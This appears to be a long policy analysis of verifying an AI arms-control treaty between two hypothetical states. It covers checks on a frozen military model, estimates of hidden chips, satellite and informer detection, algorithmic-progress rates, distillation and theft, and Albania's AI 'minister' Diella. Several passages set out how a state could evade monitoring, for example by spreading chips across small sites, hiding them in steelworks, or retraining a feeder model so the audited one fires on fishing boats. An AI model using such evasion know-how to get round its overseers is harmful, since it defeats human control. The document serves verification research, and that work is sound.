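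B can reduce the exposure by releasing updates on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, to conceal which flaws were urgent. Each update could also include some changes that B did not need. B could keep the training data in the sealed room that Cankaya proposes, but A's experts would then be unable to read the examples and would have to rely on tests alone. That may be acceptable for changes to recognition, but it is too weak for changes to the use of force, where A should insist on reading the data.

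A different design would avoid updating M so often. B could use one model to turn radar signals into a written description of the scene and let M make decisions from the description. The recognition model would need frequent updates, which could go through the routine class, while M's weights could stay frozen for years. But the recognition model would then hold some of the power over the ships. If B retrained it to describe A's fishing boats as warships, M might fire on them even though its hash still matched, so A would have to inspect and monitor both models.

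## Hidden computing power: the estimate in the AI 2040 proposal

Network taps and replay cover only the data centres that A knows about. A would also want to know how many chips B could have hidden, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives an estimate.

The group published the proposal in July 2026 as a year-by-year story of what it thinks governments should do. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. AI development then continues under a limit that the two countries raise together, and pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, explains that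 American leaders make only good decisions in the story, while other countries cheat whenever it would benefit them. The plan therefore has to work even if China hides as many chips as it can.

### From a percentage to a number of chips

The proposal estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year beforehand, and that the United States carries out its part competently too. The range covers only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, so it includes amounts that might arouse a good deal of suspicion.

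A state has to divert chips before the deal, while buyers can still get them through ordinary trade. After the deal, auditors would track each new chip from the factory. A state that began preparing earlier could presumably hide more.

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The authors expect the world to have about 200 million of them at the start of 2029, which puts their various figures on one scale:

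| Figure | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Secret Chinese project in one branch of the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate when the proposal came out | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Top of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips that Astral Codex Ten says would escape tracing | 1.5% | 3 million |

The conversion is approximate, because the deal takes full effect in early 2030, when the total would be larger. But it suggests that the 98.5 per cent of chips that Astral Codex Ten says governments could trace is the pessimistic end of the range, rounded. One author has also said that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection", which is hard to reconcile with a range that already excludes unambiguous evidence of cheating. Perhaps the range covers only the diversion of the chips, not the chance that someone discovers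 the project years later.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit, but the proposal's range is a share of the world's computing power. This difference matters more than the rounding. China had roughly 9 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, based on figures in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. If that share held, 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power would be about 15 per cent of China's, and the United States could be sure of auditing only about 85 per cent of China's.

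The authors are not very confident in the estimate. Team members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing, and they have asked other researchers to improve the analysis.

### Production records and customer lists

New chips are the easiest to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement methods, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at these companies could register each chip and follow it to an approved data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. But inspectors would also need access to factories in China, where SMIC makes chips, and production records would not help with chips that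 left the factory before tracking began.

Customer lists can fill part of that gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the stock, several times the top of the range in *AI 2040*. Governments should be able to do better than outside researchers, because they can demand the makers' own sales records.

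Knowing who owns a chip is also much easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only 15 per cent of the chips. And the name on a sales record may belong to a front company.

A also needs a reliable total for B, or it cannot tell how many chips are missing. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (April 2026) reported that a Chinese ministry had put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second. The 6,000-fold ratio comes from comparing this figure with a public ranking of supercomputers, and the article concedes that the two are not directly comparable. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. If the ministry used the same precision, its figure equals about 1.9 million H100-equivalents,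 close to the total that Epoch AI's figures imply. The official figure may therefore be unremarkable, but A could not rely on it without knowing how B counted.

### Satellites and electricity meters

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment is what gives a data centre away from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
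|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Mostly on far larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Outdoor units attached to a 12-metre container | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure for the smallest detectable site, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

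The program searched for buildings that nobody had tried to hide. B could put the chips inside an existing steelworks, where heavy power use and large cooling equipment would not look unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its sites, A cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site of the larger size would be difficult to hide. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but B can close its airspace.

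Electricity records could reveal the steady day-and-night load typical of data centres, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt site would be one among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The records also come from B's electricity companies, which would probably hand over whatever B's government told them to, and a site with its own generator might not appear in them at all.

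Spreading the chips over more sites makes each site harder to find but gives A more chances to find one. At the H100's power use, 500,000 chips would draw about 500 megawatts, which B could divide among 50 sites of 10 megawatts. If A had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, it would miss all 50 with a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. With 500 sites of 1 megawatt and a 0.5 per cent chance for each, the probability is again about 8 per cent. So B gains from splitting a site into ten only if each part is less than a tenth as likely to be found. The satellite results suggest that this may well be true as sites shrink below 10 megawatts. Newer chips also do more work for the same power, so B can fit more computing power under that limit.

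### Inspectors, informers and spies

For small sites, A would depend on people who know about them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a ban on certain AI research. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are supporting measures that would not usually count as verification, such as training researchers in the rules.

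Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective tools against secret projects. Governments are already familiar with both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Such rewards work best against projects with many staff. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can now do leading AI research, few enough for A to watch. But once AI systems do most of the work, a secret project may need little more than chips.

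Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments and recruit sources. Arms treaties from SALT I to New START protected some of this work by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only large physical traces, and research needs relatively few of them. He describes clusters with less computing power than eight H100s as effectively undetectable. About half of the new methods behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models needed no more computing power than that to develop.

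Inspectors could follow up any tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in any member state, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever requested one. Inspectors must also know where to go, and B could load a container of chips onto a lorry before they arrived. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would confess to secret work with one of its officials in the room. Lie detectors might at least help inspectors decide where to look harder, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

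Some of the mechanisms for declared sites could also expose a hidden project indirectly. If B developed a new training method in secret and then used it on its large declared clusters, inspectors reviewing the training code could ask where the method came from. Scher concedes that this would not detect a project that never used the declared machines.

### Smuggled chips as a test of tracking

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling since then gives some idea of how well anyone can track chips today. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

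Epoch AI reached the figure by averaging two estimates. The first started from public cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers, which gave a median of 700,000.

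The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both have very wide ranges. Epoch AI also gives inconsistent figures for the rate of detection, the biggest source of uncertainty in the first estimate. Its main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, and a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The median of about 25 per cent is based partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

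Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the publicly alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The checks did not establish where the missing chips had gone, and the allegation that they reached China remains unproven. Shipping records seem to reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million.

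The range in *AI 2040* is plausible if the world's stock of AI chips grows about ninefold in three years, as the proposal projects. Smugglers have already moved about twice the range's upper limit as a share of the current stock, but that share would shrink as the stock grew. If the stock reached 200 million H100-equivalents, the 660,000 already smuggled would be only 0.33 per cent of it, and even the top of Epoch AI's interval would be 0.8 per cent. If the stock only doubled by the time of a deal, today's smuggled chips alone could make up 1.5 per cent of it. However, smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from everyone. Selling them is legal in China, and many may sit in ordinary commercial data centres that China would declare.

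### MIRI's threshold of 16 chips

A treaty also has to set the size above which a group of chips must be registered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single unregistered cluster could not quickly train a forbidden model.

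A thousand such clusters working together could reach the upper limit in less than a day if they lost no time communicating. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips work on the same job over any network. The draft therefore already prohibits spreading a forbidden run over many small sites. But anyone caught with one site could deny that it belonged to a larger network, and the site alone would break no rule.

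MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an April 2026 amendment that would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. When sites train separately and combine their results only occasionally, each needs enough memory to hold a large model, and an evader could get that memory from slower chips. Nvidia's older A100, for example, has about a third of an H100's computing power, but one version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. The original rule allowed about 50 of these A100s at an unregistered site, and the new one allows 16.

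MIRI calculates that the amendment would force an evader to use five times as many sites and spend nearly twice as much. A state that badly wanted N could probably afford the extra cost. The extra sites are more of a problem, because the network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each one. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales.

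A cluster of sixteen chips is also about 600 times too small for satellites to find reliably. MIRI relies mainly on governments tracking down nearly all existing chips when the treaty starts, with informers and inspections to catch the rest. Other proposals would begin regulating at about 100 or 1,000 H100-equivalents. Those limits would be easier to enforce, but clusters of that size are still far too small to see from space.

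MIRI's threshold, like the much higher one that Baker and colleagues set, would still let B run a model on a small scale. An unregistered site may have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold a one-terabyte model. If B had trained N before the treaty, or smuggled it out of a declared data centre, it could run N on 16 H100s without registering them.

### Found, or left behind

*AI 2040* argues that a secret project would probably be discovered, and that one that escaped discovery would fall too far behind to matter. It does not claim that its plan would find every hidden chip. In its scenario, the declared sites devote about half of the world's computing power to AI research, roughly 200 times what a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have. It concludes that such a project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, an estimate that depends on how quickly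 the computation needed for a given ability falls. The plan lets the number of declared chips grow but restrains improvements in algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project.

On this reasoning, the hidden share depends on the size of the declared stock. Some readers asked why governments should not shut down the chip factories instead. One author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world full of declared ones, but might give a great deal in a world that had stopped making chips. Critics answer that a large declared stock is also dangerous, because the cheat would have far more than 1.4 per cent if the deal collapsed, or if a secret project produced a capable AI and its government then seized some of the declared data centres.

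AI 2040 says that a secret project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered, though it is less confident of this than that the project would be slow. In its scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no such project exists, partly because of much better lie detectors, which nobody has yet built. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a treaty do, because the other parts deal with chips already known to exist. Scher also calls secret data centres the hardest challenge.

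Another objection, raised by a participant in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, is that the American and Chinese governments could probably run secret projects with more computing power and expertise than any outsider. A different reader had proposed that the two governments place officials in each other's laboratories, but both would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could use it secretly. A treaty might survive that only if each government feared the technology enough to hold back without being watched.

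The argument that a cheat would be left behind does little to reassure A in the strait, because it assumes that the declared AI systems keep improving, whereas M may stay frozen for years. N only has to plan better than A's coastguard and its advisers, not match the best AI in the world, and B could run N on fewer chips than any of these methods can reliably find. A is therefore more likely to learn of N from someone who works on it, and should put more effort into protecting such people than into improving its estimate of B's chips.

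## How falling compute needs help a hidden project: rival estimates

An estimate of how many chips B could hide becomes a worse guide to what B could train over time, even if B never adds another chip. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation, so the same hidden site can train a better model each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data.

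Suppose that a model as able as N takes *C* operations to train today, and that B's hidden chips can perform *H* operations in one training run. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of *g* each year, it will be *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. B can begin once that figure has fallen to *H*, so the wait in years is

*t* = ln(*C*/*H*)/ln(*g*).

Let *C* be 5 × 10²⁶, and let the site have 10,000 H100s, about the size at which satellite images begin to reveal data centres. In a training run, each H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed. In 180 days the site performs 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of what N needs. B waits 1.9 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or six months if it falls sixtyfold a year. Researchers have published estimates at both rates.

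### How researchers measured the yearly factor

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. They collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted an equation for the prediction error:

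error = (*P*/*w*ᵅ)e⁻ᵃʸ + (*Q*/*d*ᵝ)e⁻ᵇʸ.

Here *w* is the number of weights, *d* is the amount of training data, *y* is the year of publication, and the other letters are constants. The two exponential terms represent algorithmic progress, because they let a later model reach the same error with fewer weights and less data. Computation is roughly proportional to *w* × *d*, so the estimated constants show how fast the computation needed to reach a given error falls each year. It halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

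The equation treats every company's methods in a given year as equally good, which they are not. Epoch AI reports an objection by the economist Parker Whitfill that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated, which would bring the factor down to about 1.1.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability by test scores instead. Most tests soon become too easy to be useful, so they combined 38 of them, taken by 179 models, into one scale of ability. They then assumed that

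*a* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *a* is a model's ability, *F* is the computation used to train it, and *b* is the quality of its methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same ability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation. To find *k*, they looked at three families of Llama models from Meta, each family trained by one recipe at several sizes. The average *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the factor was e^1.77, or about six.

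The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two families gave factors of five and four, and the third, Llama 3.1, gave 20. Ho and his co-authors distrusted the third result but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the families, the 95 per cent intervals range from 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a MIRI post by Scher, took a third approach. Scher asked how soon, after one model first reaches an ability, another matches it with less computation. He used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten tests. For every fifth point on the index, he listed the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The lines implied that the computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to about 30,000 per year. The average, weighted by his own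 judgement of each line's reliability, was 57, which he rounded to 60. The median was 16.

Such lines are fragile, as in the case of the 30,000 figure. Its series began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band and had used much less computation by Epoch AI's estimate, though nobody had made that much progress in a week. One critic argued in the comments that Grok 3 and the largest Llama model accounted for the high result. Scher removed both and got an average of 44 and the same median, and the critic withdrew the claim.

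Two other criticisms are harder to answer. Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, and "reasoning" models score higher partly because they do more computation each time they answer. That extra computation matters for a hidden site, because B has to run N as well as train it. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one level of ability to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. That is not far from Scher's own forecast of 20-fold, which had an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

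Epoch AI's newsletter surveyed published estimates of how fast compute needs fall, and their error bars together ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The newsletter's best guess was tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that are closer together, between roughly threefold and fourfold, but one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the price of running models rather than the computation needed to train them.

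### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, so it missed gains from fine-tuning and from teaching models to reason. The 2025 study captured some of those gains but left out distilled models, which developers train on the answers of a stronger model. Scher included them because he was measuring how fast followers catch up, and followers can use a leader's model to produce training data. Followers also know from the start that the goal is achievable.

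If B wants an ability that other models already have, B is a follower too, so Scher's question is the closest to A's. But his method is also the most sensitive to a few unusual models. A should plan on compute needs falling roughly 10- to 20-fold and treat threefold as the optimistic case.

The cause of the progress is also in dispute. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the gap, and that some methods save more computation in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in small runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extended to 10²³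 operations, the trend gives a total saving of over 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so most of that is extrapolation.

If the effect is real, a few chips in a container would gain much less from new methods than a leading company does. But it would not protect A from a site with 10,000 H100s, which is large enough to benefit from nearly all of those methods.

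### What the waiting time leaves out

The table applies the formula to the example. The last column shows how much longer B would have to wait, ln(2)/ln(*g*) years, if A found and removed half of the hidden chips.

| Yearly factor | Wait before training starts | Extra wait if A finds half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 years | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 1.2 years | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 3.6 months |
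| 16 | 0.8 years | 3.0 months |
| 60 | 0.5 years | 2.0 months |

So the faster the progress, the less A gains from each chip it finds. B also doesn't have to wait for new methods if the site is large enough. With 200,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the range in *AI 2040*, B could train N in about 72 days.

The formula underestimates how long B would take in several ways. For example, it leaves out the training run, which takes another 180 days. B could start earlier and train for longer, but with these numbers that would save at most about two months.

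B would also need computing power for experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so developers have to test them in large runs. If B spent three quarters of its capacity on such tests, *H* would be a quarter as large. The wait would then grow from 1.9 to 3.2 years if compute needs fell by a factor of three each year, or from 0.5 to 0.8 years if they fell by a factor of 60.

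Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, computing power for experiments drives algorithmic progress, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires steadily growing computing power. At a site with a fixed number of chips, the site's own discoveries would slow towards nothing, and B would depend on methods from outside. They acknowledge that the assumption about computing power is contestable. It would fail if AI systems could do the research without much extra computing power.

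Data and staff may also hold B back. Leading American developers spend billions of dollars on training data, and a secret buyer on that scale would leave a trail of contracts and payments. Large training runs also need experienced engineers, who are the most likely to reveal the project. The formula leaves out these limits, so it gives the earliest date at which A should worry but is little help in estimating when N is likely to exist.

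### Reaching a fixed ability and catching a moving leader

The formula describes a fixed level of ability, but the leaders keep improving, helped by the same new methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of greater efficiency. Under the access effect, a given ability becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more ability. They imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large company reaches a new ability first, and by the time the individual can afford it, the large company is well ahead.

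In the example, suppose that a declared project always trains with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the hidden site always has 6.2 × 10²⁵, and both use the same methods. The hidden site then stays 1.9 years behind if compute needs fall by a factor of three each year, and six months behind if they fall by a factor of 60. Faster progress shortens the delay, but the hidden site never catches up. In practice the gap may widen, because leading companies spend more each year and now keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues also count cheaper chips as efficiency gains, and a hidden site cannot buy those chips if auditors track every new one from the factory.

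They note an exception for tasks with a ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so later leaders gained almost nothing. Planning a seizure of the strait may have such a ceiling if the result depends mostly on ships and weather. B would then need only to reach the ceiling, and A's better models would not help. If instead the side with slightly better planning wins, a small lead could be decisive, but A would benefit from the leaders' progress only if its own coastguard used their models.

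### Stolen methods and copied answers

B can shorten the wait by stealing what others have developed. In January 2026, a US federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, some about how Google runs its AI data centres. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, described the case to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In the formula, a stolen method acts as a one-off cut in *C*. A method that halves the computation needed saves B as much time as doubling its chips, and is far easier to hide than the extra chips. If B steals a trained model's weights, it has no wait, because it has nothing to train.

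The other shortcut is distillation. In one early case, according to Epoch AI, researchers distilled the language model BERT into a smaller one that kept 97 per cent of its ability and took only 3 per cent of BERT's training computation. A 33-fold saving would more than cover B's eightfold shortfall, but BERT was tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a leading model. Distillation helps a developer match the model being copied but does not by itself produce a better one, so it is more useful for reaching a fixed ability than for overtaking the leader.

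Anthropic reported in February 2026 that attackers had collected over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood, who works for a policy institute that supports President Trump's AI agenda, attributes more than 13 million of them to the Chinese developer MiniMax. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and Mahmood concedes that the effect on Chinese progress is hard to estimate. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about 0.05% of a 30-trillion-token training run. Copying on that scale could improve the later stages of training but could not replace pre-training.

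Mahmood also argues that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones too consistently for independent work to explain it. This argument is weak because the waiting-time formula gives a constant delay whenever the ratio of computing power is constant and both sides have similar methods. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, an advantage of about 3.8 to one in computing power would produce a seven-month delay without any copying.

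B could copy its own declared commercial models without fraudulent accounts, because staff from the hidden site could use them as ordinary customers and save the answers. At four bytes a token, 16 billion tokens take up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Taps on the data centre would record the traffic, but it would look like ordinary customer use. An inspector who read a sample of the text might notice that somebody was collecting training data, especially if the questions covered every subject systematically.

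### Ways to lengthen the wait

One remedy is to lower the treaty's limits as methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. To keep banning models of the same ability, the limit after *t* years would have to be 10²⁴/*g*ᵗ. If *g* is six, the limit after three years would be 4.6 × 10²¹, which is below the draft's threshold for monitoring training. A single H100 at full speed would reach it in eight weeks. If *g* is 60, the limit would be 4.6 × 10¹⁸, which the same chip would reach in 78 minutes.

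The last figure is hard to believe. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their trend does not show that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one. But A cannot tell in advance where the trend will stop, so a timetable fixed in the treaty would probably be wrong. The two states could instead train a small reference model each year with the best methods they know, measure the progress, and reset the limit accordingly. The limit would still have a practical minimum, since nobody can police training runs that fit on a few chips. A limit on training computation also does little against distillation, because training a distilled copy takes so little computation.

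A second remedy is to restrict the research. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that experiments drive progress, a cap on large experiments would slow progress and leave small projects with ideas they could not test properly. A cap would work less well against improvements in data, which may need less computing power. It also would not stop B from using methods that are already public, which it could do for years. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could also run fairly large tests of its own.

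*AI 2040* combines the second remedy with a third, which is to let the declared projects grow by adding chips. Let *R* be the ratio of declared to hidden computing power. If training runs are in the same proportion and both sides use the same methods, the hidden project's delay is ln(*R*)/ln(*g*) years. With the 200-fold advantage in the plan's scenario, the delay is 4.8 years if the yearly factor *g* is 3 and 1.3 years if it is 60. A ten-year delay would require *g* to be below 1.7.

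Limiting new methods therefore lengthens the delay much more than adding chips does. If compute needs fall threefold a year, doubling the declared chips adds less than eight months to the delay, while slowing the fall to 1.7-fold a year doubles it. The extra chips would also make a collapse of the agreement dangerous. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* summarises a criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls them "dry tinder".

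The hidden project might even find a method so efficient that the ratio of chips hardly matters. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion of the proposal, pointed out that a human brain may need only about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 performs. At that rate, 20 years of a person's life is about 6 × 10²³ operations, some 800 times less than *C* in the example. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, and nobody knows how to train a machine that efficiently. Still, the comparison suggests that the requirement could fall much further, which a limit on chips alone would not prevent.

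In the strait, A and B cannot control research throughout the world, so A should make the treaty's timetable allow for its uncertainty about *g*. Suppose that when the treaty begins, A is satisfied that B has no model like N and no more than 10,000 hidden H100s. If *g* is 3, B could not have N for about 2.4 years, including the training run. If *g* is 60, B could have N in one year. A should therefore insist on searching for hidden chips and interviewing B's researchers again at least once a year, and immediately if anyone steals the weights or methods of a leading model.

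## Who decides behind an AI in office: Albania's Diella

Even if A searched B's territory every year, found no hidden chips and confirmed that M was running unchanged, B's captains might still be taking their orders from an admiral. The earlier checks go no further than M's orders, so they provide little evidence of whether the captains follow them. The closest public example of an AI that officially holds power is Diella, which the Albanian government presented in September 2025 as the world's first AI minister.

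### The promise and the record

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions through which the state buys goods and services. According to the Greek news site Reporter (2025), he promised that this would rid tenders of corruption entirely, but the government gave no details of how people would supervise the system.

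Two presidential decrees appointed Prime Minister Rama and his cabinet and made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". The magazine Kosovo 2.0 interpreted this as giving Rama political responsibility for whatever Diella does. Neither decree gave Diella any power over tenders. On 18 September, Diella's avatar addressed parliament in a recorded video and, as DW reported, called itself "constitutional", while opposition members shouted and banged on their desks.

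No published evidence shows that Diella has awarded a tender. A year after Diella's appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish what part it played in tenders, according to El País's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the network that the project was still in development and that its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

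24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a November 2026 video in which the government credited the Diella chatbot with more than 3 million interactions since its launch and with helping to issue over 160,000 documents. A new version was handling about 20,000 interactions a day. At that rate it would have handled 340,000 in the 17 days since its release, which roughly fits the 300,000 claimed in the video. But these are conversations with citizens looking for documents, and the video presented procurement reform as a further task.

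### Who runs it, and who signs

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and operates it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella has no staff or budget of its own. AKSHI reports directly to Prime Minister Edi Rama, as Nicole Anliker wrote in a Swiss newspaper. So an American company trained the weights, and an agency under Rama controls the scaffold.

A commentator told Kosovo Online in *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* that the officials who sign procurement decisions are the ones who make them. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of the law in October 2026, when it refused a request from 39 opposition members of parliament to strike out the decrees' references to Diella. It published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges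 found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. They also found that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility for anything done through it stays with the official who holds that power by law.

The Court did not rule on the merits because it found that the decrees set no general rule and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. Two judges dissented, arguing that only a human being can be a minister and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image. The Court interpreted the decrees and did not investigate how officials use the system.

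AKSHI is also at the centre of a criminal investigation. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that they suspected its managers of manipulating tenders, and two senior officials were placed under house arrest, Tirana Times reported. The prosecutors allege that the officials favoured a criminal group in return for bribes. IntelliNews's *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by mid-August they had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, and that authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. They had not indicted anyone, and the investigation was still open in mid-September.

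No court has tried these allegations. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's own development, and El País found no indication that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. The case still matters for Diella because the people who write its instructions and feed it documents work for the agency under investigation, and they will be able to influence who wins if it ever awards tenders.

### Formal and real authority

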